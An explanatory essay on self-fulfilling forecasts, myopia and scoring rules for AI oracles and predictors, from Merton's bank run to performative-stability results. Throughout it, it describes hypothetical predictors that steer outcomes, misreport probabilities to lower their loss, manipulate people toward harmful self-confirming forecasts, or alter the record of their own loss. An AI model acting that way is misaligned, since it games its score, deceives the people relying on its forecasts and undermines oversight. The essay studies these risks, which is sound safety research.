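# Predictors that should not steer what they predict: myopia, self-fulfilling forecasts and the conditioning of predictive models

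## Forecasts that change their own outcome, and what myopia was meant to prevent

A forecast that people read can change the event it describes. Economic forecasts affect prices, election polls affect turnout, and a warning that a bank is in trouble can make it fail. Researchers call this performativity. A forecast is self-fulfilling if publishing it causes what it predicted, and self-defeating if publishing it prevents that.

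This effect matters for AI because one proposal for making very capable systems safe is to build systems that only predict and never act. If developers reward such a system for accuracy, and its forecasts influence what happens, it may score better by pushing the world towards outcomes that are easy to forecast. Myopia is meant to prevent this. A myopic predictor chooses each output only for that output's immediate score, not to make later predictions easier or bring about later outcomes.

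### The bank run

The sociologist Robert Merton named the self-fulfilling prophecy and gave its standard example. In *The Self-Fulfilling Prophecy*, Merton (1948) imagined a run on the Last National Bank in 1932. The bank is flourishing, with much of its money in liquid form, until a rumour spreads that it is insolvent. Some depositors believe the rumour and queue to withdraw their savings, the queue alarms others, and within two days the bank is insolvent. Merton contrasted this with astronomy, where predictions about the return of Halley's comet do not affect its orbit. He also noted that the error is hard to correct afterwards, because whoever spread the rumour can cite the collapse as proof of having been right all along. He called the result a "reign of error".

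Biggs (2011), in *Self-Fulfilling Prophecies*, makes that misunderstanding part of the definition. The first depositor believes the bank is insolvent and withdraws, the second sees this, comes to the same belief and withdraws too, and others follow until the bank fails. The depositors then conclude that they were responding to the facts, when their belief caused the failure. Biggs also loosens Merton's requirement that the original belief be false. Sometimes the belief is neither true nor false beforehand, but a different belief would have produced a different reality. He calls such beliefs arbitrary, and arbitrariness is more troublesome than falsity for anyone designing a predictor.

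Merton discussed the self-defeating forecast in a footnote, where he called it the "suicidal prophecy". Traffic is the usual example. If a service announces that a road is clear, drivers switch to it and the road fills up. Palacio-Vera (2023), in *A reconsideration of the theory of social predictions*, attributes the difference between self-fulfilling and self-defeating forecasts to how people act on their expectations of one another. Depositors in a bank run withdraw their money because they expect others to withdraw, while drivers avoid a road they expect others to take.

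Software now makes many forecasts of this kind. A poor credit score raises the cost of borrowing, which makes default more likely. *Self-fulfilling Prophecies in Practical and Automated Prediction* also discusses predictive policing, in which software marks an area as a likely crime hotspot, the police send extra patrols there, and the patrols record more crime than they otherwise would have. The forecast then comes true in the records even if the actual amount of crime has not changed.

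### When a correct public forecast exists

Numbers make the problem easier to see. Suppose a bank fails with probability 0.1 if nobody publishes a forecast about it. If a forecaster publishes a probability of failure p, some depositors take fright, and the bank then fails with probability

f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p.

The reaction function f gives the event's probability once the forecast p is public. The 0.1 represents the bank's own weakness, and the 0.5 measures how strongly depositors respond.

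A forecaster who correctly works out the 0.1 and publishes it will be wrong, because publishing it raises the bank's probability of failure to 0.15. Publishing 0.15 instead raises the probability to 0.175, and publishing 0.175 raises it to 0.1875, so each corrected forecast is also wrong. The economist Oskar Morgenstern had this kind of regress in mind in 1928 when he argued that accurate public forecasts of the economy were impossible in general.

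One forecast, however, remains correct after it is published. It is called a fixed point, and it satisfies f(p) = p. Setting p = 0.1 + 0.5p gives p = 0.2. If the forecaster publishes 0.2, depositors react, and the bank fails with probability 0.2. This is twice the risk the bank faced before the forecast was published, and the forecast causes the increase.

Two papers published in 1954 showed that this holds beyond the example. Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani studied prices, and Herbert Simon studied elections, where a poll may draw voters to the leading candidate or to the underdog. Grunberg and Modigliani distinguished a private prediction, which has no effect on events, from a public one, which may. They asked whether a public prediction could alter events and still come true. All three concluded that it could, provided the reaction function is continuous (has no jumps).

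Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Performative Prediction*, present Simon's argument as a drawing exercise. A square has the forecast on its horizontal axis and the resulting outcome on its vertical axis, both running from 0 to 1, and the two are equal along the diagonal. The reaction function is a curve from the left edge to the right edge. If it is drawn inside the square without lifting the pencil, it must touch the diagonal, and any point where it does is a fixed point. In symbols, f(p) − p is at least 0 when p = 0 and at most 0 when p = 1, so if f is continuous, the difference must be exactly 0 for some p from 0 to 1. Brouwer's fixed-point theorem generalizes this result to any number of variables.

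The successive corrections to the bank forecast happen to converge to 0.2, but the theorem does not require convergence. Grunberg and Modigliani (1965), in *Reflexive Prediction*, corrected a philosopher who thought it did. Suppose publishing a probability p of a traffic jam makes the actual probability 1 − p. A forecaster who starts at 0.3 and keeps correcting will alternate between 0.7 and 0.3 forever, even though there is a fixed point at 0.5.

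Rochberg (1967), in *Some Comments on the Problem of Self-Affecting Predictions*, quotes at length the conclusion of one of the 1954 papers, which is only that a correct public prediction is possible wherever a correct private one is. To make that prediction, the forecaster also has to know the reaction function, including how far people will believe the forecast. Palacio-Vera thinks this requirement is so strict that forecasters may never find the right number. In the bank example, a forecaster who overestimates the depositors' response as 0.5 when it is really 0.25 will publish 0.2 and see banks fail at a rate of 0.15. Jordan (1980), in *On the predictability of economic events*, found that in a model of a whole economy under uncertainty, a statistically correct public prediction may not exist unless it is based on a very narrow class of data.

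*Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (Perdomo, 2025) removed some of these obstacles by proving that a learning algorithm can find forecasts that match outcomes on average without knowing the reaction function, by publishing forecasts and observing what follows. The average error shrinks roughly in inverse proportion to the square root of the number of cases observed. The result holds even if the reaction function has jumps, because the algorithm can randomise. Suppose a government rescues a bank whenever the published probability of failure reaches 0.5, and lets it collapse otherwise. No single forecast is correct, because anything below 0.5 makes failure certain and anything from 0.5 up prevents it. A forecaster who tosses a coin to choose between 0.49 and 0.51 will still match outcomes on average, since about half of such banks will fail. Only a test fine enough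 to separate forecasts of 0.49 from forecasts of 0.51 would reveal the error.

### Several correct forecasts

So a correct public forecast can usually be had, and the harder problem is that there may be more than one. Suppose depositors shrug off low forecasts, panic at high ones, and change their minds quickly in between. The reaction function is then S-shaped. A rough version, with straight lines between the points given, might run like this:

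| Published forecast p | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 | 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probability of failure f(p) | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

The curve meets the diagonal at 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a forecaster who publishes any of these values will be exactly right. The forecast of 0.5 is unstable, since a forecaster who starts at 0.6 and keeps correcting will drift up towards 0.9, and one who starts at 0.3 will drift down towards 0.1. It is also nearly useless, because half of the banks that receive it will fail, as predicted, but it doesn't help identify which ones. Perdomo proved in general that a forecast can match outcomes this well and still be no more accurate on individual cases than the worst available forecast.

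Either of the other two forecasts would be accurate if published. At 0.1 the bank will probably survive, and at 0.9 it will probably close. Accuracy therefore can't settle which number to publish, and neither can the bank's finances, which are the same in both cases. This is a numerical example of Biggs's arbitrary belief. A person or system has to choose the number, and that choice largely decides whether the bank survives.

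### Oracles and how to score them

An oracle is an AI system whose only output is an answer or a forecast. "Predictor" is a newer and broader word for the same thing. An agent, by contrast, sends messages, spends money or runs code in pursuit of a goal. If that goal is badly chosen, the agent can do damage directly, before anyone has approved its actions. An oracle leaves action to people, who can check its answer against other evidence or ignore it. *Unbiased Canonical Set-Valued Oracles via Lattice Theory* (Heitzig, 2026) also describes a more ambitious hope, that a system which only reports what it believes would never acquire the drive to reshape the world, the trait that makes goal-directed agents dangerous.

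The bank example shows the problem with this hope: an oracle cannot act directly, but depositors who hear its answer can withdraw their savings. Heitzig does not consider this influence a defect, since people consult an oracle in order to act on what it tells them. He sees the danger in how the oracle chooses among several self-consistent answers, because whatever rule it uses could introduce a preference about the world. That seems the right place to draw the line, since nobody would have a reason to build an oracle whose answers influenced no one, even though it would be safe.

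Whether an oracle develops such a preference depends partly on what its developers reward. The natural thing to reward is honesty about probabilities, and statisticians have a tool for this, the proper scoring rule. It is a way of scoring probability forecasts under which a forecaster does best by reporting his or her true belief, provided the report does not affect the outcome. The best-known example is the quadratic or Brier loss. Let y be 1 if the bank fails and 0 if it survives. The loss is

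(p − y)²,

and a lower loss is better. If the true probability of failure is q, and the forecast has no influence on it, the expected loss is

q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p² = (p − q)² + q(1 − q).

The first term on the right is the penalty for reporting something other than q, and it is zero only when p = q. The second term measures the event's inherent uncertainty. For the bank whose depositors don't read the forecast, q is 0.1. An honest forecast of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.09, a forecast of 0.2 has 0.10, and a forecast of 0.5 has 0.25. Exaggerating in either direction raises the expected loss, and so does hedging towards the middle.

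All of this assumes that q is fixed. A forecaster that cannot influence q cannot change the second term, so it can improve its score only by moving p closer to q. If q depends on p, the forecast can affect both terms.

### Two levels of myopia

Myopia was meant to keep a predictor from exploiting the effect of its forecasts on outcomes, and it comes in two strengths. In the weaker form, the predictor aims for the best score in the present episode, the stretch of activity over which the developers compute one score, and gives no weight to anything after it. In the stronger form, the predictor is myopic about the single output and gives no weight even to the next forecast in the same episode.

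Suppose an oracle publishes a forecast every morning for a month of whether the bank will fail that day, and the developers add up its Brier losses over the month. The reaction function f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p applies each day until the bank fails. If the oracle publishes the fixed point, 0.2, its expected loss is 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 a day. The bank lasts about five days on average, so the expected total is roughly 0.8. If the oracle instead publishes 1 every morning, the bank fails each day with probability 0.6, and the expected loss rises to 0.4 a day. But the bank then lasts only about 1.7 days on average, and no losses accrue after it fails, so the expected total falls to about 0.67.

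An oracle that is myopic about the episode therefore gains by wrecking the bank early. One that is myopic about the single output does not, because today's loss of 0.4 is worse than 0.16 and it ignores the easy forecasts later in the month. Neither would accept a worse score this month to make next month easier. Much of the early appeal of myopia was that it prevents long schemes, in which a system accepts a poor result now to gain influence later. Even myopia about the single output does not remove the incentive to steer, since a forecast can still affect the outcome against which its developers score it.

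Researchers disagree about what would make a predictor describe the world without choosing among the worlds its answers could bring about. Some hold that ordinary training gives a predictor no reason to steer. Others would score only the answers that nobody reads, and still others would change how answers are scored or what form they take. A 2023 research programme proposed using language models as predictors by conditioning them, which means giving a model some observations and sampling its predictions of what would be found alongside them. The Scientist AI work of 2025 and 2026 would exclude from training any signal that comes from the effects of predictions.

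## The case that rewarding accuracy rewards steering

A predictor scored only on its error can improve its score by modelling the world better or by making the world easier to predict. Some researchers conclude that a capable enough predictor will end up doing both.

### The Predict-O-Matic

Abram Demski, an AI alignment researcher, wrote a short story about this worry, *The Parable of Predict-O-Matic* (2019). In the story, a company is building a machine that will answer any question about the future and learns by reducing its prediction error. People at the company argue about whether the machine is safe, and they notice different incentives.

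An intern in the story argues that so many people will consult the machine that its answers will move share prices and votes. Several answers may then be correct once announced, as 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 were for the bank with the S-shaped reaction function, and the machine has to pick one. If it picks the one with the lowest error, it will favour answers that make the world predictable, even if that world is terrible. The story's example is Orwell's image of a boot stamping on a human face forever, which it calls "a nice reliable outcome".

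An economist points to an opposite incentive, which arises if the machine works internally like a prediction market, where traders profit by correcting the current forecast. A trader who can influence events can profit by betting on something unlikely and then making it happen. For example, the head of a company could bet against it and then ruin it.

By the end of the story, one part of the machine has begun to think strategically. It skews some answers to serve its own purposes, which makes them less accurate, but the learning process keeps it because its useful predictions more than make up for the loss.

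Nuño Sempere (2020), in *Real-Life Examples of Prediction Systems Interfering with the Real World*, looked for these problems outside fiction and found several cases of the economist's incentive. In 2017 an unknown pollster, Delphi Analytica, published a probably fake poll that put the musician Kid Rock ahead of Senator Debbie Stabenow in Michigan. On the betting site PredictIt, the price of a share in her re-election fell from 78 cents to as low as 63, and anyone who knew the poll was coming could have profited. Kid Rock later said he would take a "hard look" at running. Sempere's one clear example of the intern's incentive, to make the world more predictable, is the permanent surname, which states imposed to make people easier to tax and conscript. In all of these cases people did the steering, for ordinary motives. The cases are evidence that influence over a predicted outcome is worth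 having, but they are weak evidence about what a trained system would learn.

Myopia about each output removes some of the story's incentives, including any incentive to simplify the world over a long series of predictions. Demski argued in *Partial Agency*, also from 2019, that training on one question at a time does little to reinforce a habit that lowers accuracy now and raises it later.

The economist's incentive depends on how the developers score its forecasts. If they score it only on its own Brier loss, it gains nothing from surprising outcomes. If they instead reward it for improving on a rival's forecast, even a myopic economist can gain on a single question by making the rival's forecast wrong.

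The strategic part in the last scene isn't myopic, whatever the developers intended. *Partial Agency* also allows for this case, in which a component gives myopic answers throughout training while having longer-term aims.

The intern's worry applies even to a fully myopic predictor. In a comment on John_Maxwell (2019), *The Dualist Predict-O-Matic ($100 prize)*, Demski listed ways such a machine could go wrong. He separated strategies that lower the loss over the long term from self-fulfilling prophecies that lower it on a single question, which a fully myopic predictor can still make. He added that a predictor may drift into these prophecies without searching for them. For example, a person might often ask the machine what he will do next, and tend to follow the answer when he can see how. Predictions that work well as suggestions come true more often, so the machine makes more of them,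 and his behaviour becomes more predictable without his intending it.

### How bad a self-confirming forecast can be

Stuart Armstrong argued in 2019 that self-confirming predictions can be arbitrarily bad. His example, in *Predicting perverse donors*, is a rich donor who is willing to give up to £2,000,000 to a cause and has already written a cheque for £1,000,000. The donor first asks the recipient to predict the amount, then replaces the cheque with one for £1 less than the prediction. The only accurate prediction is £0, and the recipient gets nothing. If the donor always writes £1 more than the prediction, the only accurate prediction is £2,000,000.

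An adjustment of a penny would have the same effect as one of £100, and the amount of the original cheque makes no difference either. The accurate prediction depends only on how the donor responds to predictions, not on what would have happened without one. Armstrong also considered accepting any prediction within £1 of the truth. Every amount from £0 to £2,000,000 then counts as accurate, so the tolerance doesn't bring the answer any closer to the original cheque.

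The same thing happens to a bank whose depositors follow the forecast very closely. Let f(p) = a + 0.99p, where a is the probability of failure without a published forecast. The only correct public forecast is the fixed point, 100a, which is 0.1 for a bank with a = 0.001 and 0.9 for a bank with a = 0.009. Publishing the correct forecast for the second bank raises its probability of failure from 0.009 to 0.9.

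Armstrong concedes that real donors don't behave like this, and that most outcomes depend only weakly on what people predict about them. He worries more about forecasts that change what people attempt. The owner of a million-dollar company with a yearly profit of $100,000 asks an AI to predict next year's profit. If the answer is zero, the owner assumes the AI has foreseen some disaster and closes the company, so the profit is zero. If the answer is ten million, the owner looks for the one project that could earn that much, cancels the others and puts all the money into that one, which may then succeed.

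His most extreme case is a predicted profit of £192,116,518,914.20. If letters are numbered by their place in the alphabet, the digits spell SUPERINT, a hint that the owner should build a superintelligence, which would then make the profit match the prediction. The AI only has to notice that predicting this number would make it come true, and doesn't need to want a superintelligence.

It is doubtful whether a predictor would ever find such an answer. A commenter objected that a simple predictor can't discover strategies that are absent from its training data. Armstrong replied that it could learn them gradually. People already adjust their behaviour a little in response to ordinary forecasts, so a predictor can learn which of them confirm themselves best and, over time, build up experience of influencing people. Armstrong's account of how a predictor would learn this is a conjecture. The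 donor example shows only that being self-confirming doesn't limit how bad a forecast's consequences can be.

### What the Brier loss rewards

Armstrong's predictor at least ends up with an answer that is true once announced. A predictor that minimises its expected loss may not do even that. If it publishes p, the bank fails with probability f(p), which takes the place of the fixed probability q in the earlier formula. The expected Brier loss is then

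(p − f(p))² + f(p)(1 − f(p)).

The first term now penalizes dishonesty, and the second penalizes unpredictability. The second penalty is largest when the real probability is 0.5 and is zero when the outcome is certain.

For the original bank, with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p, the two terms add up to 0.1 + 0.3p.

| Published forecast p | Real probability f(p) | Dishonesty | Unpredictability | Expected loss |
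|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.10 | 0.0100 | 0.0900 | 0.10 |
| 0.1 | 0.15 | 0.0025 | 0.1275 | 0.13 |
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.1600 | 0.16 |
| 0.5 | 0.35 | 0.0225 | 0.2275 | 0.25 |
| 1 | 0.60 | 0.1600 | 0.2400 | 0.40 |

The forecaster scores best by reporting 0, announcing that the bank can't fail while knowing that one such bank in ten will. Compared with the honest fixed point of 0.2, this report adds 0.01 to the penalty for dishonesty and takes 0.07 off the penalty for unpredictability.

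The false forecast helps the bank here, which fails half as often as it would after an honest one, but only because of the numbers chosen. If a bank's own weakness is a instead of 0.1, the expected loss is a + (0.5 − 2a)p. This rises with p when a is below 0.25 and falls with p when a is above it, so the forecaster's best report is always 0 or 1. Take two banks with weaknesses of 0.24 and 0.26. The forecaster reports 0 for the first, which fails with probability 0.24. It reports 1 for the second, and depositors then raise that bank's probability of failure from 0.26 to 0.76. The expected loss is 0.24 in both cases, so the score does not reflect this increase in risk.

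A forecaster required to be honest could still steer the outcome when more than one forecast would be honest. Suppose another bank has an S-shaped reaction function, with stable fixed points at 0.30 and 0.95. At a fixed point the dishonesty term is zero and the loss is p(1 − p), which is 0.21 at 0.30 and 0.0475 at 0.95. A forecaster that optimizes only for accuracy will therefore publish 0.95 and bring about a near-certain failure, although a forecast of 0.30 would have been just as honest.

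### Why no proper scoring rule avoids this

Another proper scoring rule might do better than the Brier loss. Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues examined proper scoring rules in general in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (2023). They assumed that the forecaster knows the reaction function and that the person who sets the scoring rule doesn't. They call a forecast performatively optimal if it has the best expected score, taking into account its own effect on the outcome. For the original bank and the Brier loss, the performatively optimal forecast is 0.

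They also used a bank run as an example, with the reaction function

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9).

Its fixed points are 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9. Under the Brier loss, forecasts of 0.1 and 0.9 each have an expected loss of 0.09. A forecast of 1 has a lower expected loss, 0.054, although the bank then fails about 95% of the time.

The cause lies in the shape that every strictly proper scoring rule must have. Let G(p) be the expected score of an honest forecast of p, where higher scores are better. The statisticians Tilmann Gneiting and Adrian Raftery showed in 2007 that G must be strictly convex, which means that it curves upwards like a bowl. They also showed that a forecaster who reports p when the truth is q expects to score

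G(p) + g(p)(q − p),

where g is the slope of G. This is the height, at q, of the straight line that touches the bowl at p. Such a line lies below the bowl everywhere except where it touches, so lying costs points when q is fixed. But a bowl also rises towards at least one of its ends, and honest forecasts near that end earn more than honest forecasts at the bottom. A flat G would remove the reward for steering, but the penalty for lying would go with it.

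Oesterheld and colleagues used this to prove that, for any strictly proper rule and any fixed point short of complete certainty, there is a reaction function for which that point is the only fixed point but a different forecast scores better. The proof begins with an imaginary world in which every forecast comes exactly true. Every forecast is honest there, so the forecaster picks one with a high expected score, G. The proof then moves every probability slightly towards a chosen point. If that point is 0.3, for example, the reaction function could be f(p) = 0.9p + 0.03. Now 0.3 is the only fixed point, and its Brier loss is 0.21. A forecast of 0 is no longer accurate, because the event still happens 3% of the time, but its loss is only 0.03. A predictor may therefore fail to give the honest answer even when there is only one and it is harmless.

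These cases are also typical. If the best forecast lies strictly between 0 and 1, the expected loss must be level there, since otherwise a small change would improve it. For the Brier loss this condition works out as

p − f(p) = f′(p)(p − ½),

where f′(p) is the slope of the reaction function, or how strongly the outcome responds to a small change in the forecast. The left side is the forecaster's error. It is zero only if the forecast has no influence at that point or equals exactly one half. Oesterheld and colleagues proved a general version: if chance picks the reaction function from a suitably smooth distribution, the probability is zero that any forecast strictly inside the range is both optimal and honest.

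The error can be small, though. If the reaction is weaker, with f(p) = 0.16 + 0.2p, the fixed point is still 0.2. The report with the lowest loss is 0.1, which makes the real probability 0.18, but misreporting lowers the loss only from 0.16 to 0.154.

### How large the errors can get

The same equation limits the error under the Brier loss. A probability is never more than ½ away from ½, so the error can't exceed L/2, where L is the steepest slope of f. If L is below 1, the distance from the fixed point can't exceed L/(2(1 − L)). For the original bank, the error is 0.1 against a limit of 0.25, and the distance is 0.2 against a limit of 0.5. A bank whose own weakness is just under 0.25 comes very close to both limits.

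The logarithmic rule, which developers use to train language models, does somewhat better, limiting the error to about 0.22 times the slope. Its penalty for giving zero probability to something that then happens is infinite, so it also rules out false certainty. Under this rule, the best report for the original bank is about 5%, and the bank then fails about 13% of the time.

For events with two outcomes, Oesterheld and colleagues found that a designer can make the error as small as desired by letting the slope of G grow exponentially, as e^(Kp), which limits the error to L/K. Keeping the bank forecast within 0.01 of the truth requires K = 50, but a small misreport is then penalized about 4,000 times as heavily near a probability of 2/3 as near 1/2. An AI trained this way might learn almost nothing about forecasting near 1/2, and a human expert would face payments of millions of dollars in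 one part of the range and a few cents in another. Oesterheld and colleagues also proved that every rule with such a tight guarantee has this unevenness, and that it grows exponentially as the permitted error shrinks.

Under an exponential rule, the forecaster still chooses between fixed points, favouring either the highest or the lowest one. A designer could pick the version that favours low probabilities of failure, but would then have to know in advance, for every question, which outcome is the good one.

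This partial solution fails when there are three or more possible outcomes, as there are for most interesting questions. Suppose the bank may survive, fail or be bought by a rival. A forecast is now a point in a triangle, and G is a bowl above it. Level curves run around the bowl and join forecasts that would score equally well if they were honest. A forecaster can shift its report along one of these curves and lose little expected score. If depositors happen to react to that shift by moving the real probabilities to where G is higher, the forecaster gains more than it loses. A designer could deter this only by making the curve bend sharply, and a curve that encloses a good part of the triangle can't bend sharply everywhere. Oesterheld and colleagues proved that for every proper rule some reaction function leaves a substantial error, and that when influence is weak, the smallest error a designer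 can guarantee shrinks no faster than the influence does.

They then ran simulations with the Brier loss to see how large the errors usually are. With two outcomes and linear reaction functions, the worst errors equalled the theoretical limit for every slope up to 0.5. Above 0.5, the worst errors shrank, because almost any forecast comes roughly true as the slope nears 1.

Of 1,000 random reaction functions with five outcomes, 948 gave a result within the time allowed. The average error, measured as the straight-line distance between the published and the real probabilities, was 0.10. Overstating one outcome's probability by 0.07 and understating another's by 0.07 would produce an error of that size. The middle half of the runs had errors between 0.042 and 0.138. The average distance from the fixed point was larger, at 0.15. The theoretical limits were much higher than the actual errors in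 these runs, by 0.40 on average.

These figures assume that forecasts strongly influence outcomes. The average strength of influence in the five-outcome runs was about 0.56, slightly more than in the bank example, and nobody has shown that real forecasts have that much effect on most of the things people want to predict. Where influence is weak, the limits are smaller too, and the misreporting may be too small to notice. The choice between fixed points does not shrink in the same way, because it arises where people react strongly to forecasts.

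### What the argument assumes

These results all apply to a predictor that estimates how people will react to each possible answer and gives the one with the highest expected score after that reaction. Oesterheld and colleagues also show that a predictor has no incentive to raise its score by influencing the outcome if it treats the outcome as fixed while adjusting its report. Many training methods work in roughly that way.

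Developers could still produce a score-optimising predictor deliberately, by testing different answers on the public and reinforcing whichever scored best. AI safety researchers plan for systems that optimise their scores. For example, Redwood Research's *Recursive forecasting* proposes a way to get long-range forecasts from models that optimise only for their scores on checks made soon after they answer.

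Such a predictor might also arise by accident. In the discussion of *Partial Agency*, Wei Dai suggested that training could produce a system whose own goal is a low recorded loss. It would answer ordinary questions well, and once it understood the world well enough, it might change the outcome, or even the computer's record of it, to match its answer. Another commenter thought this unlikely, because such a goal requires a detailed model of the machine the system runs on, and training would probably settle on something simpler first. Wei Dai replied that with varied enough data and enough further training, the simpler goals would do worse, and training might eventually replace them.

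## The case that ordinary training gives no reason to steer

To steer, a predictor has to compare its possible answers by the scores they would earn after people react to them. Ordinary machine learning does not involve this comparison. In supervised learning, developers collect questions whose outcomes they already know, let the model predict each outcome, and adjust the model to bring its prediction closer to the recorded one. The model's predictions cannot change the recorded outcomes, so training cannot reward it for influencing them. On this view, training does not teach a predictor to steer, though it might still do so for some other reason.

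### The dualist predictor

John Maxwell made this case in 2019 against the Predict-O-Matic story. He called present learning algorithms "Cartesian dualists" about themselves, after Descartes's separation of the mind from the physical world. They look for patterns in data about themselves as they would in any other data. A capable predictor may know that a machine called the Predict-O-Matic exists and is usually right, but it would model that machine like any other object. Maxwell thought developers would need special code to give the predictor an "ego", a link between that machine and itself.

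Maxwell drew a comparison with a stock analyst who thinks Acme Corp is overvalued and will still be overvalued in a month. The analyst realises that publishing this would make investors sell, which could make the forecast wrong, and so looks for a different column that would remain true after investors had read it. Finding such a column is a separate task from forecasting, and Maxwell expected that a predictor would not do it unless someone built it in.

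Some questions depend on what the predictor itself will say next. To answer one fully, it would have to simulate itself, and each simulation would have to start another. At worst the program never finishes, which is useless but harmless. Otherwise it uses a rough model of itself, such as a summary of how its past answers turned out.

A commenter, Bunthut, showed how a rough model could cause trouble. Suppose the predictor believes that the metal box on the desk, which is the predictor itself, always picks whichever self-fulfilling answer leads to the most paperclips. Its owner asks how likely some digital records are to survive for 100 years. That depends on how carefully the owner protects them, which in turn depends on what the box says. People who distrust digital records buy more paper, and more paperclips, so the predictor expects the box to give the lowest self-fulfilling probability.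 The predictor therefore announces that number, which is correct once announced. The belief about the box becomes true even though the predictor has no ego. Bunthut gave no reason why a predictor would start with such a belief, so this is more a gap in Maxwell's argument than a forecast of what would happen.

Evan Hubinger, an AI safety researcher, doubted that dualism would last. A model that predicts a world containing itself needs information about its own way of predicting both in the machinery that makes predictions and in its picture of the world. Training favours simple models, and a single copy serving both purposes, which Maxwell called an ego, would be simpler. Maxwell objected that this was like expecting a file-compression program to compress its own source code unusually well because it "already knows about itself". Hubinger answered that a modern network learns nearly all of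 its prediction process, so the duplication would be real. They did not settle the question, but even if Hubinger is right, a model can know which forecasts are its own without having learned to use them to its advantage.

### Two gradients for the same bank

Steve Byrnes (2019), in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, based the reassuring argument on how training changes a model. In self-supervised learning, a model learns to predict parts of the data that developers have hidden, as language models do with the next word. Byrnes considered the fear that such a system would manipulate people into feeding it files of only zeros, because these are easy to predict.

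Byrnes replied that gradient descent, the usual training method, is retrospective. After a bad prediction, it changes the model's internal numbers so that the model would have been more likely to get that item right. If the model happened to develop a trick for getting easier files later, further updates would be as likely to remove it as to keep it. He added that this holds only if developers fix the training data and their order in advance.

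The bank with f(p) = 0.1 + 0.5p shows what the method does and does not measure. Once the outcome y (1 or 0) is known, the slope of the Brier loss with respect to p is 2(p − y). Averaged over many such banks, the slope is

2(p − q),

where q is the probability of failure. Gradient descent lowers p when the slope is positive and raises it when the slope is negative. The update treats q as given, although q in fact equals f(p). Putting in f(p) gives 2(p − 0.1 − 0.5p) = p − 0.2, so learning settles at 0.2, the honest fixed point.

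A learner whose gradient runs through f behaves differently. It works from the expected loss as a function of the forecast, which for this bank is 0.1 + 0.3p. The slope is 0.3 everywhere, so the learner keeps lowering p until it reaches 0. The difference between the two slopes is

f′(p)(1 − 2p),

which is the effect on the loss of moving the outcome. At p = 0.2 this comes to 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Ordinary training leaves this term out.

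Suppose both learners start at 0.5, and each update subtracts a tenth of the slope.

| Updates | Forecast, outcome treated as given | Forecast, gradient through f |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 1 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| 10 | 0.30 | 0.20 |
| 20 | 0.24 | 0 |
| 50 | 0.20 | 0 |

The first step is the same for both learners because the extra term is zero at one half. After ten updates the second learner's prediction happens to match the honest answer, but it then keeps falling.

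Programmers can get the first behaviour even when the computer has a formula for f. They use a stop-gradient, an instruction to use a number but treat it as a constant when calculating slopes. Treutlein and Hudson (2023), in *Stop-gradients lead to fixed point predictions*, worked out the slope of the expected score under any smooth proper scoring rule once a stop-gradient is in place. It is

g′(p)(f(p) − p),

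where g is the slope of the bowl G from the earlier proofs. Wherever the bowl is properly curved, this is zero only at a fixed point. Training on recorded outcomes has the same property without any special instruction, because a 0 or a 1 in a file carries no formula connecting it to the forecast.

This protection is easy to lose, however. Reinforcement learning that strengthens whichever answer scored best leads to a forecast of 0, and so does a program that learns the average score of each possible forecast and picks the one with the highest average. Treutlein and Hudson also warn about searches over training methods. If developers train twenty versions of the bank predictor on live forecasts and keep the one with the lowest total loss, they will favour a version that publishes figures near 0, even if every update in every version treated the outcome as fixed.

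### When the answers affect the data

Within weeks, Byrnes had doubts about systems whose answers affect the data they receive next. In *Self-Supervised Learning and Manipulative Predictions* (2019), he imagines engineers asking a system to name a promising material for solar cells, then feeding it journal articles about whatever it names. Suppose papers on pyrite tend to be confusing and papers on hematite clear. A system that evaluates the answer and the articles together may rate the hematite version as more plausible, and so answer "hematite" because of the articles that would follow.

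The commenter interstice pointed out that this would be a mistake in probability. If the system answers "pyrite", a pyrite article is certain to follow, so the confusing article should not count against the answer. Gradient descent on the next word would not teach the habit either. Byrnes accepted the logic but still expected the mistake to happen sometimes. Someone who thinks x is likely and y is unlikely, and then learns that x causes y, should usually decide that y is more likely. People often decide that x is less likely instead, and a system that relies on rules of thumb may do the same. Its answers would then depend on their consequences, even though no training update had rewarded that dependence. Byrnes had no example from a real model and asked readers to look for one.

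Lukas Finnveden, replying to Maxwell, thought the whole disagreement depended on where the data come from. If the outcomes predate the model, its predictions can't affect them. But developers might let the model publish forecasts and score each one once the outcome is known. They could think they were still doing supervised learning even though the forecasts had become more like actions. Finnveden expected a trial-and-error learner to end up searching for self-fulfilling answers. For the original bank, though, it would end up at 0, which isn't self-fulfilling. Maxwell said he had been thinking of supervised learning.

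Live training with the ordinary gradient falls between these cases, because forecasts affect the data but each update ignores that effect. In 2020 Perdomo, Zrnic, Mendler-Dünner and Hardt analysed a version of this for prediction models in general. They called a model performatively stable if it is the best model for the outcome distribution it produces, with that distribution held fixed. The 2025 survey *Incentive-Aware Machine Learning* explains performative stability as calibration to the outcomes that predictions induce, instead of to past data.

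The obvious way to look for a stable model is to release one, fit a new model to the resulting data, and repeat. In the bank example, this matches the forecaster's successive corrections. Under a strictly proper scoring rule, the best forecast for a fixed outcome probability is that probability, so a probability forecast is stable exactly when it is a fixed point. The stable forecast for the bank is therefore 0.2, while the performatively optimal forecast is 0.

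Perdomo and his colleagues proved that repeated retraining converges if the loss is smooth and strongly convex (curved upwards by at least some minimum everywhere) and the data do not react too strongly to the model. If any of these conditions fails, it may never settle. Anagnostides, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Computational Complexity of Performative Prediction*, write the condition on strength as

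ρ = Lβ/α < 1.

Here L measures how far the data move when the model changes, β limits how fast the slope of the loss can change, and α is the loss's minimum curvature. For the Brier loss, α and β are equal, so ρ is the steepest slope of f. The original bank has ρ = 0.5, and each retraining halves the distance to 0.2. A bank with a slope of 0.99 needs 69 retrainings to halve that distance.

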